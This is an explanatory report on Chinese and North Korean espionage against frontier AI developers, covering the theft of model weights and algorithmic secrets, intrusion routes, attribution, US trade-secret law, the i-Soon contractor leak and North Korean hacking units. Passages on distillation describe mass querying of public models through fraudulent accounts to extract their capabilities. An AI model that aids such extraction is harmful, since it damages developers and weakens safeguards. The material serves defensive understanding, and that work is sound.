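# Chinese and North Korean espionage against AI developers

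## What do spies want from an AI company, and how do they get it?

Espionage against AI developers is the secret or deceptive taking of their technology, data or know-how for the benefit of a foreign state. China and North Korea both have intelligence services that target foreign technology companies. China's main civilian service, the Ministry of State Security (MSS), works at home and abroad, and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) has its own cyber and signals intelligence units. Outside analysts attribute most of North Korea's known hacking groups to one agency, the Reconnaissance General Bureau (RGB). Both states also use contractors and companies with no official standing. The main targets are frontier developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which train the most capable AI models.

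A frontier model costs a fortune in chips, electricity and researchers' time, and China is short of the chips. US export controls have left the country with a large and growing deficit in computing power, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a Washington think tank's argument for tougher countermeasures, and industrial espionage is one way its developers and ruling party try to make up the difference. When Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 people from industry, government and research what AI security most needed, a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came out as the most important item. (Three of the authors work for a company that sells security services to AI labs, though the ranking came from the participants.)

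### What there is to take

The most obvious target is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Whoever has them can run the model. They are stored in very large files on the servers that train the model and answer its users; outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, in the terabytes. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, focuses on weights because they are so expensive to produce. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense but still needs computing power to run the model, though far less than training required. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the layout of the network, which an engineer might infer from the weights. The developer's monitoring and usage limits do not apply to a stolen copy.

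The file's size makes it easier to protect. Few employees need to read all of it, so a company can keep it behind interfaces that let them use it without copying it, and terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice than a page of notes.

Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods, code and know-how that let a developer train a better model with the same computing power, such as ways of cleaning data before training or refining a model afterwards. They often fit on a page of notes. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found them scattered across code, design documents, internal messages, slides for executives and researchers' heads. It gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its further training. Someone who had obtained that technique before its publication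 could have improved every language model they trained from then on, though the technique alone would not have given them a model to deploy.

The value of stolen methods for building AI models depends on who steals them. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite this as a sign of what is at stake. The trend probably overstates what a thief would gain, since many of the methods behind it appeared in open papers. Their better argument is that stolen weights give the thief one working model, which starts to become outdated at once, while a stolen method can go into every later model. But a method is little use without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, and a rival may discover the same method independently within weeks. A state with a serious AI industry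 should therefore want the methods at least as badly as the weights, while a state without one can do little with them except pass them on or sell them.

Source code contains working implementations of many of these secrets, and copies sit in shared repositories and on engineers' own machines. A person can memorize a short trick but not a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines, so a thief who wants the pipeline has to copy files. Training data is bulkier and generally less valuable to steal, because developers scrape much of it from the public web or buy it from commercial aggregators. The exception is material that experts are hired to write or grade, which a rival cannot scrape. CNAS considers China's industry for producing such material underdeveloped.

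A developer's hardware teams have designs for chips and data centres, as do its suppliers, manufacturers and building contractors. Stolen designs could directly help China ease its shortage of computing power, but a thief with a chip design still needs a factory that can make the chip.

Customers' conversations are valuable to spies as ordinary intelligence. They can show what an official is drafting or where an engineer is stuck, which has little to do with building a rival model. The developer may hold the logs, or a cloud company such as Amazon may hold them if the customer reaches the model that way. Developers whose models search code for security holes also hold lists of unrepaired flaws. Such a list is tiny and loses its value as the flaws are repaired, but until then it can be used to break into other people's computers. An attack through a flaw for which the maker has no fix is called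 a zero-day attack, and states pay well for the means to carry one out.

### The routes in

RAND listed 38 ways to obtain model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 ways to obtain algorithmic secrets, adding simple ones such as former employees talking and strangers reading a laptop screen over its owner's shoulder. Most of these methods fit under six headings.

Remote intrusion means breaking in over a network, with a stolen password, a deceptive message or a software flaw. Intruders operating from China took intellectual property from Google this way in 2009, and RAND counts Google among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

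In a supply-chain attack, the intruder first compromises a supplier, service or piece of software that the target relies on. In 2020, investigators discovered that attackers had hidden malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software, and that thousands of customers had installed the update. AI developers are exposed to these attacks because they build on a lot of open-source software that strangers maintain.

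A recruited insider already has legitimate access and acts for money, out of loyalty or under threat. Dongfan Chung, a Boeing engineer, kept documents about the Space Shuttle at home to benefit China, and a federal court convicted him of economic espionage in 2009. A planted employee uses deception to get a job that comes with access to the company's systems. North Korean IT workers, for example, take remote technical jobs abroad under false identities and send their pay to the state.

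Attackers can ask a public model huge numbers of questions and train another model on the answers, a technique called distillation that requires no break-in. Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges between its model Claude and three Chinese developers, and CNAS describes one network that ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts in parallel.

The remaining method is physical access. An engineer from a supplier used a phone to photograph a tyre-assembly machine inside Goodyear's factory in Topeka. Goodyear had fenced the site and made visitors agree not to take pictures, according to the appeal judgment cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024). Better equipment is also cheap. RAND cites a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of the computer it is plugged into.

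Real operations combine several of these methods. The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted in 2025 consistently ranked human intelligence as the most worrying, including employees who reveal things in casual conversation without having been recruited. They also judged that attackers of every grade, including amateurs, could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and compromised open-source software. These findings are expert judgements rather than counts of incidents. In RAND's earlier interviews, experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking and weak attackers, but much less about human, physical and supply-chain operations or what the strongest states can do. That is roughly what one would expect if the best operations never come to light, as several of the national security experts RAND interviewed believed. RAND has since sorted the defences into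 five security levels, one for each grade of attacker.

### How investigators decide who did it

Attribution, the judgement of who was behind an intrusion, usually begins with grouping break-ins that involve the same malicious software, servers or habits. Analysts treat these as the work of one team, called a threat group, often long before they know who the team is. Microsoft names such a group "Storm" followed by four digits until it has high confidence about the group's origin or identity.

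Linking a cluster of activity to a country takes other evidence. Pauses at night and on public holidays suggest a time zone, though Beijing shares one with Singapore and Perth, and Pyongyang shares one with Seoul and Tokyo. The choice of targets narrows the possibilities further, since few governments are likely to want information on both Tibetan exiles and jet-engine makers. Investigators occasionally gain access to an account or server the intruders used and find real names, chat logs or payment records. An indictment can make such evidence public and sometimes names individual officers. It is still only an accusation, however, and the evidence mostly goes untested because people in China or North Korea seldom appear before an American court. Governments also have intercepted communications and human sources, which they rarely disclose, so the public has to decide how far to trust the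 agency that reached the conclusion.

Shared tools are weaker evidence than they look, because sharing makes it hard to tell one team from another. In January 2026 the security company CrowdStrike split one North Korean group into three, and in a passage that Cyber Daily quotes, it called the split "a deliberate challenge" to its own previous attribution. CrowdStrike's *LABYRINTH CHOLLIMA Evolves into Three Adversaries* reasonably interprets the tools and servers that the three still share as a sign of central coordination.

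The labels for a group's ties to a government have no enforced definitions. Microsoft counts as a nation-state actor anyone who acts on behalf of a state-aligned programme or under its direction, whether for espionage, money or revenge. "State-sponsored" normally has a similar meaning, that a government directs, pays or knowingly supports the group. "Linked" and "nexus" mean there is a connection but don't specify what kind, so they can cover a contractor or a criminal with friends in government. A softer label does not necessarily mean weaker evidence. When CrowdStrike and Microsoft began to match their lists of groups, CrowdStrike called Volt Typhoon "Chinese state-sponsored" and Secret Blizzard "Russia-nexus" in the same sentence, even though the US government attributes Secret Blizzard's best-known spying tool outright to Russia's security service.

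Investigators differ in how confidently they attribute attacks because they have different evidence and face different risks in naming a culprit. A security company sees its customers' machines, while an intelligence agency may have read the attackers' mail. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, spoke only of an activity cluster called StellarParticle when he testified to a Senate committee in February 2021, after the SolarWinds breach. CrowdStrike's *Naming Names* explains that company policy ruled out naming Russia at that point. The US government named Russia's foreign intelligence service two months later. In intelligence usage, "high confidence" describes the quality of the evidence and does not mean certainty. Companies also use the phrase, but they don't always show their evidence.

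Security companies use different names for the same groups. Microsoft uses weather, with Typhoon for China and Sleet for North Korea. CrowdStrike uses animals, with Panda for China and Chollima, a winged horse of Korean legend, for North Korea. Google's Mandiant unit uses numbers, with the prefix APT (advanced persistent threat) for established groups and UNC for uncategorised ones. The matches below come from Microsoft's list as of April 2026. A blank means the list has no equivalent.

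| Microsoft | CrowdStrike | Google | Other name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antique Typhoon | | | Storm-0558 |
| Brass Typhoon | Wicked Panda | APT41 | Barium |
| Gingham Typhoon | Kryptonite Panda | APT40 | Leviathan |
| Purple Typhoon | Stone Panda | APT10 | MenuPass |
| Salt Typhoon | Operator Panda | | GhostEmperor |
| Silk Typhoon | Murky Panda | | Hafnium |
| Violet Typhoon | Judgment Panda | APT31 | Zirconium |
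| Volt Typhoon | Vanguard Panda | | Bronze Silhouette |
| Storm-1982 (China) | | | SweetSpecter |
| Diamond Sleet | Labyrinth Chollima | | Lazarus |
| Emerald Sleet | Velvet Chollima | | Kimsuky |
| Jade Sleet | Labyrinth Chollima | | Storm-0954 |
| Jasper Sleet | | | Storm-0287 |
| Onyx Sleet | Silent Chollima | APT45 | Andariel |
| Sapphire Sleet | Stardust Chollima | UNC1069 | BlueNoroff |

The rows are approximate. Labyrinth Chollima appears twice because Microsoft divides the same activity differently. The list does not yet reflect CrowdStrike's January 2026 split.

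### Espionage, economic espionage and trade-secret theft

US law distinguishes three offences that people often treat as one. Espionage in the strict sense concerns national defence information, and giving it to a foreign government can carry a life sentence. The espionage statutes don't normally cover a private company's commercial secrets.

Under U.S. law, economic espionage means stealing, copying or knowingly receiving a trade secret while intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government, or an organisation or agent of one (18 U.S.C. § 1831). An individual faces up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million. Ordinary trade-secret theft, under section 1832, carries up to ten years and doesn't require a link to a foreign state. But prosecutors must prove that the thief intended to benefit someone other than the owner economically, that the thief knew or intended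 that the owner would be harmed, and that the secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. An economic espionage charge requires none of these three things. The Congressional Research Service notes that the benefit to the foreign government can be strategic or reputational as well as economic.

Under both sections, a trade secret is information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect and that has value because others do not know it. Weights and unpublished training methods would seem to qualify easily. Information an employee has only memorized might also qualify, according to the Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret*, a model instruction for juries in the western states. A researcher's general skill does not, but the line between skill and secret is awkward to draw in a field where people often change employers and take their methods with them.

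A foreign government's involvement is the harder element to prove. A company counts as a foreign "instrumentality" only if a government substantially owns, controls or directs it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *1128. 18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Four* quotes legislative history under which a state majority shareholding is not enough on its own, and the government must direct the company's activities in practice. Where a foreign company steals for itself, the charge is ordinary trade-secret theft under section 1832. A conviction under that section does not rule out a state's involvement, because prosecutors may have suspected it but lacked the proof. A conviction under section 1831 does not show that a government asked for the material or received it, because the offence depends on what the defendant knew or intended. For an attempt or a conspiracy, the Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage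 (18 U.S.C. § 1831)* does not require the information to have been a trade secret, provided the defendant reasonably believed it was.

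## Who spies on foreign technology for China, and how capable are they?

It is hard to prove that a thief worked for the Chinese government, partly because so many government offices hire hackers. The Ministry of State Security (MSS), the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and the police all break into foreign computers, using both their own officers and hired companies. As far as outsiders can tell, no single agency directs all of this hacking.

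### The services

The Ministry of State Security (MSS), founded in 1983, handles foreign intelligence, counterintelligence and some political security. Its provincial departments and city bureaus, rather than its Beijing headquarters, carry out much of its hacking. US indictments have tied the hacking groups APT10 to the bureau in Tianjin, APT40 to Hainan, APT31 to Hubei and Hafnium to Shanghai. These offices sometimes work independently, so several could target the same company at once.

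The PLA used to have a worse reputation than the MSS for stealing commercial secrets. In 2014 US prosecutors charged five officers of its Unit 61398, in Shanghai, with hacking American industrial firms. At the end of 2015 the PLA moved its cyber units into a new Strategic Support Force, which it dissolved in April 2024. Those units now form a Cyberspace Force under the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Western governments trace most of the economic hacking they have publicly blamed on China since 2015 to the MSS and its contractors. The two agencies may have divided the work this way, or the PLA may have become better at hiding its hacking.

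The Ministry of Public Security (MPS) is the national police. Abroad, it mostly pursues dissidents and critics, but it hires some of the same contractors as the MSS. *Foreign Intelligence Hackers and Their Place in the PRC Intelligence Community*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, links the use of contractors to Xi Jinping's more aggressive policies. Those policies created extra work, which the services' officers appear to have shared with hired firms.

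### How a contractor sells hacking

The best evidence about that market is a leak of more than 570 internal files from Anxun Information Technology, a Shanghai company better known as i-Soon. Someone posted them on the code-sharing site GitHub on 16 February 2024. They include chat logs, contract books, price lists and product manuals. Employees told the Associated Press that i-Soon and the police were investigating how the files got out, which in effect confirms that they are real. *A comprehensive analysis of I-Soon’s commercial offering*, from the French security company HarfangLab, found no sign of tampering but could not rule it out. Many of the files are sales material and probably exaggerate what i-Soon could do.

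Wu Haibo, a veteran of an early "patriotic" hacker group called the Green Army, founded i-Soon in 2010. The company had over 100 employees at its largest and took in tens of millions of dollars in 2021, according to the US Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* of eight i-Soon employees and two MPS officers, made public in March 2025. It worked for at least 43 MSS or MPS bureaus. The leaked contract books also list the military and other private companies as customers, and many of those companies are similar to i-Soon.

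*The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024), a four-part study by Germany's domestic intelligence agency, the BfV, reconstructs an i-Soon operation in four steps. First, the customer chose a target and said what it wanted, and i-Soon drew up a plan. The company then assembled a team and picked or built the tools. Next, the team broke in, copied the agreed data and looked for anything else useful. Finally, i-Soon gave the customer technical support. The contracts had discreet titles. A "Network Technology Service Contract" covered the acquisition of email accounts, and the BfV thinks a "Technical Cooperation Agreement" was probably an order for a hack.

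i-Soon charged the equivalent of $10,000 to $75,000 for each inbox it got into, and extra for analysing the contents, according to the US Department of Justice. Customers who preferred to do their own hacking could choose from 22 products priced between 30,000 and 800,000 yuan (about €3,500 to €103,000), including phishing software simple enough for untrained users. The company also taught police officers how to hack. These were not comfortable margins. In a chat from July 2022, two of its people grumbled that clients were offering 70,000 to 80,000 yuan a month for work they wanted 100,000 for.

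i-Soon's staff sometimes broke into targets that no customer had requested, or took more than a contract required, and then looked for a buyer. They once offered customers a sample of data about NATO's secretary general, but the customers weren't interested. A company with valuable files can therefore become a target before any official has asked for its secrets. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, told Krebs on Security (2024) that the government's targeting requirements drive the competition among contractors. The NATO episode suggests that contractors also guess at those requirements, sometimes wrongly.

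i-Soon was not very good at breaking in. It boasted of a "zero-day vulnerability arsenal", yet HarfangLab found no sign that it could turn software flaws into working attacks itself, and it relied mostly on deceptive emails. In October 2017 its employees sent such emails to more than 100 accounts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency and got nothing, according to the US Department of Justice. They still breached important targets around the world over ten years. The company's harder problem was sorting what it stole, and it sold software that used machine learning to classify emails and map who wrote to whom. An AI developer should find that uncomfortable, since its algorithmic secrets are scattered through exactly this kind of correspondence.

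The files contain much less about the theft of AI technology. The American victims in the indictment are newspapers, dissidents, a religious organisation, a state legislative body and government agencies. Fortune (2025) reported that a separate indictment charged two other men, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, with hacking for profit against victims that included US technology companies. i-Soon is good evidence of how Chinese agencies buy hacking and how little they pay for it, but weak evidence of what the best Chinese teams can do.

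Contractors also give the government "a layer of plausible deniability", according to the IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre. Beijing responded to the leak by making data about government contracts a state secret, according to the BfV.

### What the law and the plans add

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts in accordance with law". Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. Critics argue that the two articles together let the agencies conscript any Chinese company or employee, including those abroad.

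Huawei, the telecommunications equipment maker, disputed this by filing an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun with US regulators. The opinion said that no Chinese law allowed the state to force a company to plant back doors in its equipment. Those who read the law narrowly also point to the words "in accordance with law" and to Article 8, which requires intelligence work to respect people's lawful rights. Donald Clarke, a scholar of Chinese law at George Washington University, answered that the text hardly matters, because a Chinese company cannot realistically refuse the security services. Clarke's argument seems stronger, but if he is right, the 2017 law changed less than its critics suppose, since the services could already pressure people before it existed. The legal duty also isn't evidence that anyone has asked a particular engineer for anything.

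The rules on software flaws are more concrete. Regulations issued in July 2021 require makers of networked products to report flaws in those products to China's industry ministry within 48 hours, but only encourage independent researchers to report. The BfV describes the rules more broadly, saying that all companies operating in China must report flaws they find within 48 hours and may not disclose them elsewhere. The rules also forbid anyone to pass an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. The government takes the rules seriously. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business, which had reported a severe flaw in the widely used Log4j software to its American maintainers without telling the ministry first.

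Reports of flaws go into several databases that the security agencies can read. One is run by the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which outside analysts identify as part of the Ministry of State Security (MSS). Germany's domestic intelligence agency, the BfV, says the center makes the contents available to offensive hackers. Contractors also submit flaws to this database. i-Soon, a partner of the lowest grade, had to supply at least five ordinary flaws a year. If the system works as described, the state learns of a flaw while the maker is still writing the fix, and can exploit it in the meantime.

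The best direct evidence that flaws travel this way concerns a hacking contest, the Tianfu Cup. In a leaked chat, i-Soon's managers discussed flaws that contestants had demonstrated there, which the MPS collected and gave to favoured provinces such as Jiangsu. *Same Same, but Different* (2024), a study of the leak by the American security firm Margin Research, concludes that the contest probably supplies flaws to the police. But i-Soon's managers expected to get only demonstrations of the flaws, which take skill to turn into reliable attacks, and decided to wait for someone else to do that work. HarfangLab's assumption that the reporting databases work the same way is plausible, but nobody has published a case that traces a flaw from a mandatory report to an attack.

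Officials learn what the state values from its industrial plans. A 2017 plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and the State Council's "AI Plus" programme of 2025 aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that AI must be treated as a strategic industry (translated in Cowhig, 2026). These plans and statements don't order anyone to steal, but they do mean that a bureau or contractor with an AI company's files can expect somebody in the system to want them, which was not true of the NATO data.

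### How capable are they?

The top Chinese teams have zero-days. Google counted 12 that Chinese state groups used in 2023 and five in 2024. The drop is a reason to be cautious about Microsoft's 2022 suggestion that the reporting rules explained a rise in Chinese zero-day attacks. These counts include only detected attacks, and they are so small that one busy team could change the trend.

Often the attackers don't need zero-days. They favour routers, firewalls and other equipment at the edge of a network, which faces the internet, seldom runs security software and can give access to everything behind it. In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries reported that Salt Typhoon had successfully hacked telecommunications networks using publicly known flaws, and that they had seen no use of zero-days. The networks' owners could have installed fixes for those flaws. An AI developer could therefore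 stop some state-sponsored intrusions by installing fixes promptly, though it couldn't rely on that to stop a determined team.

Chinese groups hide where an attack comes from by routing it through networks of hijacked home routers, cameras and office devices. A connection may then seem to come from a house in the victim's own city. Several groups can use the same network at once. In September 2024 the FBI took control of one such network, which had included more than 200,000 devices at its largest. The FBI said that Integrity Technology Group, a publicly traded Beijing company, ran it. i-Soon sold a related service called the "Anonymous Anti-Tracing Wall".

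There is strong evidence that intruders can stay in networks for long periods, including two cases in which investigators examined the compromised machines directly. In February 2024, US agencies and their allies reported that Volt Typhoon had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. In 2025, Google investigated a campaign against technology companies, law firms and others, and found that the intruders had gone unnoticed for 393 days on average. They operated from equipment that ordinary security software doesn't monitor.

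There is weaker evidence that the hacking is increasing. CrowdStrike reported 38 percent more intrusions by China-linked groups in 2025 than in 2024, according to *China Steals AI Capabilities It Can’t Build, Cybersecurity Firm Says* (2026) from NTD, a broadcaster hostile to the Chinese Communist Party. CrowdStrike sells protection against such groups, and its figure depends partly on who its customers are and how well it detects intrusions.

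### What governments say in 2026

The US intelligence agencies' Annual Threat Assessment of March 2026 again ranks China as the most active and persistent cyber threat to American government, company and infrastructure networks, as The Cyber Express reported. The agencies expect that Chinese cyberattacks would cause "significant but recoverable disruptions" to US transport if the United States intervened in a war over Taiwan. When presenting the assessment, Director of National Intelligence Gabbard (2026) testified that China and Russia were the most persistent and active threats. She also called China the most capable competitor in AI and said that it aims to displace the United States as the leader by 2030.

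The assessment gives oddly few details. The 2025 edition named Volt Typhoon, as MeriTalk reported at the time. The new one doesn't explicitly mention Volt Typhoon or Salt Typhoon, which BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, a British analysis, calls a significant omission. Montgomery and Yang (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, also complain in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* that it hedges on specific operations now under way. The change could reflect diplomacy, since Gabbard's testimony praised progress between Trump and Xi, but no public evidence settles that. The omission is not evidence that the intrusions have stopped.

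US agencies were more direct about AI in September 2026, when the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI warned that Chinese AI companies were using distillation against American frontier models (Townsend 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). The agencies accused companies, so they did not need to show that China's intelligence services took part.

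Allied governments broadly agree about the threat. *Cyber menu 2025*, from Estonia's cyber agency, RIA, reports that in May 2025 Britain's cybersecurity agency called China the main threat to British cybersecurity, and the Czech Republic blamed APT31 for an attack on its foreign ministry. In September 2025 the BfV's deputy head, Sinan Selen, said that Russia and China had both stepped up their operations against German businesses. He was speaking at the launch of a survey by the trade association Bitkom that put businesses' losses at €289 billion, according to Yeni Şafak's *Russia, China stepped up cyberattacks targeting German businesses, spy agency says* (2025). That total includes data theft, industrial espionage and sabotage, so it doesn't show how much China stole. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand,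 warned that frontier AI could reshape hacking within months.

These governments share intelligence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent findings would be. The Czech attribution and the German analysis of i-Soon are stronger evidence than the general rankings because each concerns a particular set of events or files.

### What Beijing says

China denies the allegations. A government spokesperson said China had "no links" to the activity in the i-Soon files and that it prosecutes all kinds of hacking. The embassy in Washington later suggested the American charges were a "smear" and asked for proper evidence, according to Fortune. The contract books and the named police officers are fairly good evidence, though no court has tested the indictment. Beijing has not explained how its denial fits with the fact that i-Soon's main customers were China's security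 agencies.

China also makes accusations, mostly against the US National Security Agency (NSA). In 2022 China's virus response centre said that the NSA had broken into Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does aerospace and military research. The investigators cited activity during American working hours and tools resembling ones that a group called the Shadow Brokers had stolen from the NSA and published. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three alleged NSA employees and accused them of cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security (MSS) accused the NSA of spying on the centre that keeps China's standard time.

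China's accusations may well be true, and Western companies use similar reasoning when they blame China, but outsiders can check little of the Chinese evidence. Anyone could have reused the Shadow Brokers' tools once they were published. Cary argued in 2024 that Chinese reports rely on old American leaks and seldom include the technical data that other researchers would need to test them. American indictments also leave out evidence, but Western security companies routinely publish samples and server addresses that their rivals can examine.

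In September 2026, security minister Chen Yixin wrote in the journal of China's internet regulator that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber were signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking and a serious risk to Chinese infrastructure. He also complained about foreign export controls and closed models. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that Chen did not claim anyone had used either model against China and did not mention China's own operations. A year earlier, Chen had called foreign efforts to hold back China's cyber industry the greatest external risk to the country's cybersecurity, according to *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (Jiang, 2025). A minister who holds these views has a defensive reason to want a look inside those models, apart from any help they might give Chinese developers.

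### What the United States takes from China

The United States spies on Chinese technology companies. In 2014, *The New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* published documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The documents describe an operation called Shotgiant, in which the NSA got into servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen and copied emails and source code. The agency wanted to learn whether Huawei worked with the PLA and to exploit the equipment Huawei sold to other countries.

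The US government defends its own spying by saying that it does not pass stolen secrets to American companies for commercial gain. A 2014 presidential directive forbids collecting trade secrets for that purpose, and in 2015 Xi and Barack Obama each promised that their governments would not carry out or knowingly support such theft online. The distinction is real, but it leaves the United States free to take a Chinese company's technology for reasons of national security, which both governments now believe AI affects. In December 2024 China's computer emergency team accused US intelligence of stealing trade secrets from two Chinese technology organisations, one of them a research unit that designs advanced materials. American officials have not confirmed this.

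Nothing as solid as the Huawei documents has surfaced about a Chinese AI developer. But the CIA set up one centre for China and another for technology in 2021, and at least one of them has probably taken an interest in companies such as DeepSeek.

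## Who hacks for North Korea, and what do they want?

North Korea's hackers and IT workers belong to offices of the army, the ruling party or the ministries, and the companies they claim to work for are usually fronts. The country has no private hacking market like the one i-Soon sold into. The fullest public account of who belongs to which office is *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of 11 governments including the United States, South Korea and Japan. They say they are filling the gap left when Russia vetoed the UN's own panel of experts in March 2024. *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), from the North Korea research site 38 North, ranks the account among the most comprehensive available. But many of the MSMT report's footnotes cite only unpublished information from an unnamed member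 government, which outsiders can't check.

### The Reconnaissance General Bureau

The RGB is North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency, and the MSMT places eight of its hacking groups in three units.

| Group | Unit | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| TraderTraitor | 110 Research Institute | The largest cryptocurrency thefts |
| CryptoCore | 110 Research Institute | Cryptocurrency theft, with less skill and many targets |
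| Citrine Sleet | 110 Research Institute | Cryptocurrency theft, often through fake trading software |
| Temp.Hermit | 110 Research Institute | Supply-chain and disruptive attacks |
| Kimsuky | 63 Research Center | Intelligence on foreign policy, mainly South Korean and American |
| Konni | 63 Research Center | Intelligence on Russian foreign policy |
| TA408 | 63 Research Center | Aerospace, defence and pharmaceutical companies |
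| Andariel | Office 970 | Weapons, aerospace and nuclear technology |

The MSMT uses "Lazarus" only for the four groups in the 110 Research Institute, though people often use it for any North Korean hacker. One of the four, Temp.Hermit, is known for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, and the 2017 WannaCry outbreak, which infected more than 300,000 computers.

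APT37 spies on defectors, human rights groups and the South Korean government. It is part of North Korea's Ministry of State Security rather than the RGB. That ministry has the same English name as China's MSS but is not connected to it.

Analysts at Google Cloud published a similar breakdown in 2023, but only by agency. They also found that the groups had shared more tools and targets since the pandemic. This scheme's attributions to agencies are therefore more reliable than its attributions to individual offices.

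The RGB may also have changed its name. Daily NK's *North Korea elevates intelligence capabilities with new unified spy agency* says that it is now the Reconnaissance Information General Bureau and combines satellite, cyber, signals and human intelligence. Daily NK, a Seoul news site that relies on anonymous contacts in the North, cites one of them for this. HRNK's *The Reconnaissance General Bureau* (2026), a study from a Washington human rights group, uses the old name.

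### Research Center 227

Most public information about Research Center 227 also comes from Daily NK. In March 2025, Daily NK's *N. Korea ramps up cyber offensive* reported that Kim Jong Un had ordered the RGB to set up the centre in Pyongyang and that work had begun on 9 March. The RGB planned to recruit about 90 outstanding graduates, who would write hacking programs but not carry out attacks. They were to look for ways to get past security systems, steal financial assets, use AI to steal information, and automate its collection and analysis.

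The story comes from a single anonymous Daily NK source. Other outlets repeated it, including TechRadar in *North Korea unveils new military unit targeting AI attacks*, and Daily NK also published the later article that described the centre as already at work. The MSMT attributes the news to Korean media, but its footnote also cites a member government, which may have confirmed the story independently or read the same article. The centre probably exists, but Daily NK's source was describing plans, and the MSMT doesn't link any tool or intrusion to it.

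### Who runs the IT workers

IT workers answer to a wider range of bodies than the hackers do. The Munitions Industry Department, which oversees the ballistic missile programme, has the most front companies. The ministries of defence, atomic energy, state security and public security also run teams. So do the academy that develops advanced weapons and Office 39, a party office that raises money for the leadership. Each body can spend part of its workers' earnings on its own projects, including weapons.

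Nobody has a firm figure for those earnings. The MSMT estimates $350 million to $800 million for 2024, a range that CSIS's *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker* repeats. *North Korean agents pretending to be IT guys* (Gerut, 2025) reports a much lower FBI estimate of hundreds of millions to $1 billion over five years. The MSMT's own worker count also suggests lower earnings. It counted roughly 1,600 to 3,100 workers at home and abroad in early 2025, with a typical quota of at least $10,000 a month. At that rate they would bring in about $190 million to $370 million a year, mostly below the MSMT's range for 2024. The count may be too low (the MSMT calls it conservative), or a few very high earners may raise the average.

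Some IT workers also steal from their employers. CSIS says those at cryptocurrency companies have taken hundreds of millions of dollars. That is hard to reconcile with the MSMT's tables, which list only about $23 million in thefts attributed to IT workers between January 2024 and September 2025.

Gerut describes the IT workers as separate from the hackers, though close enough to share intelligence. The MSMT found more overlap. One hacker managed the accounts that hundreds of IT workers used to find jobs, and a team of IT workers has planted malicious software on its leader's orders since at least June 2023. So an employer that discovers a fake worker can't assume the worker was only after the salary.

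### Money

Cryptocurrency theft is the best documented of North Korea's aims, because transfers appear on public ledgers and an exchange cannot easily hide that its customers' money is missing. In February 2025 TraderTraitor stole nearly $1.5 billion from Bybit, an exchange in Dubai, through a supply-chain attack. The hackers compromised the computer of a developer at Safe{Wallet}, whose software Bybit used to approve transfers. They then changed what that software displayed, so that Bybit's staff signed over control of the wallet while thinking they were approving a routine internal transfer. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea five days after the theft.

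That was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record until 29 October 2026, when thieves took about $6.4 billion from Binance. Chainalysis, a company that traces such transfers, attributed the theft to TraderTraitor about eight hours after it began (*The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit*, 2026). The thieves had mixed the money with funds stolen in September from another exchange, Bitget, in a theft investigators had also blamed on North Korea. They also reused old addresses and moved the money in automated bursts. This is decent evidence, but part of it depends on the Bitget attribution being right.

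TRM Labs, a competing company, reached the same conclusion. Its *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* counts 100 thefts since 2017 and dates $7.4 billion of the $12.8 billion to 2026. Five thefts account for $9.1 billion: Binance, Bybit, the Ronin network (over $600 million in 2022), Bitget, and DMM Bitcoin ($308 million in 2024).

According to 品傳媒's *北韓駭客占今年加密駭案損失近89%* (2026), a Taiwanese report, Chainalysis has a higher total of $13.2 billion since 2021, but it was unclear whether this included Binance. It almost certainly did, because TRM's total covers more years and would be only about $6.4 billion without Binance.

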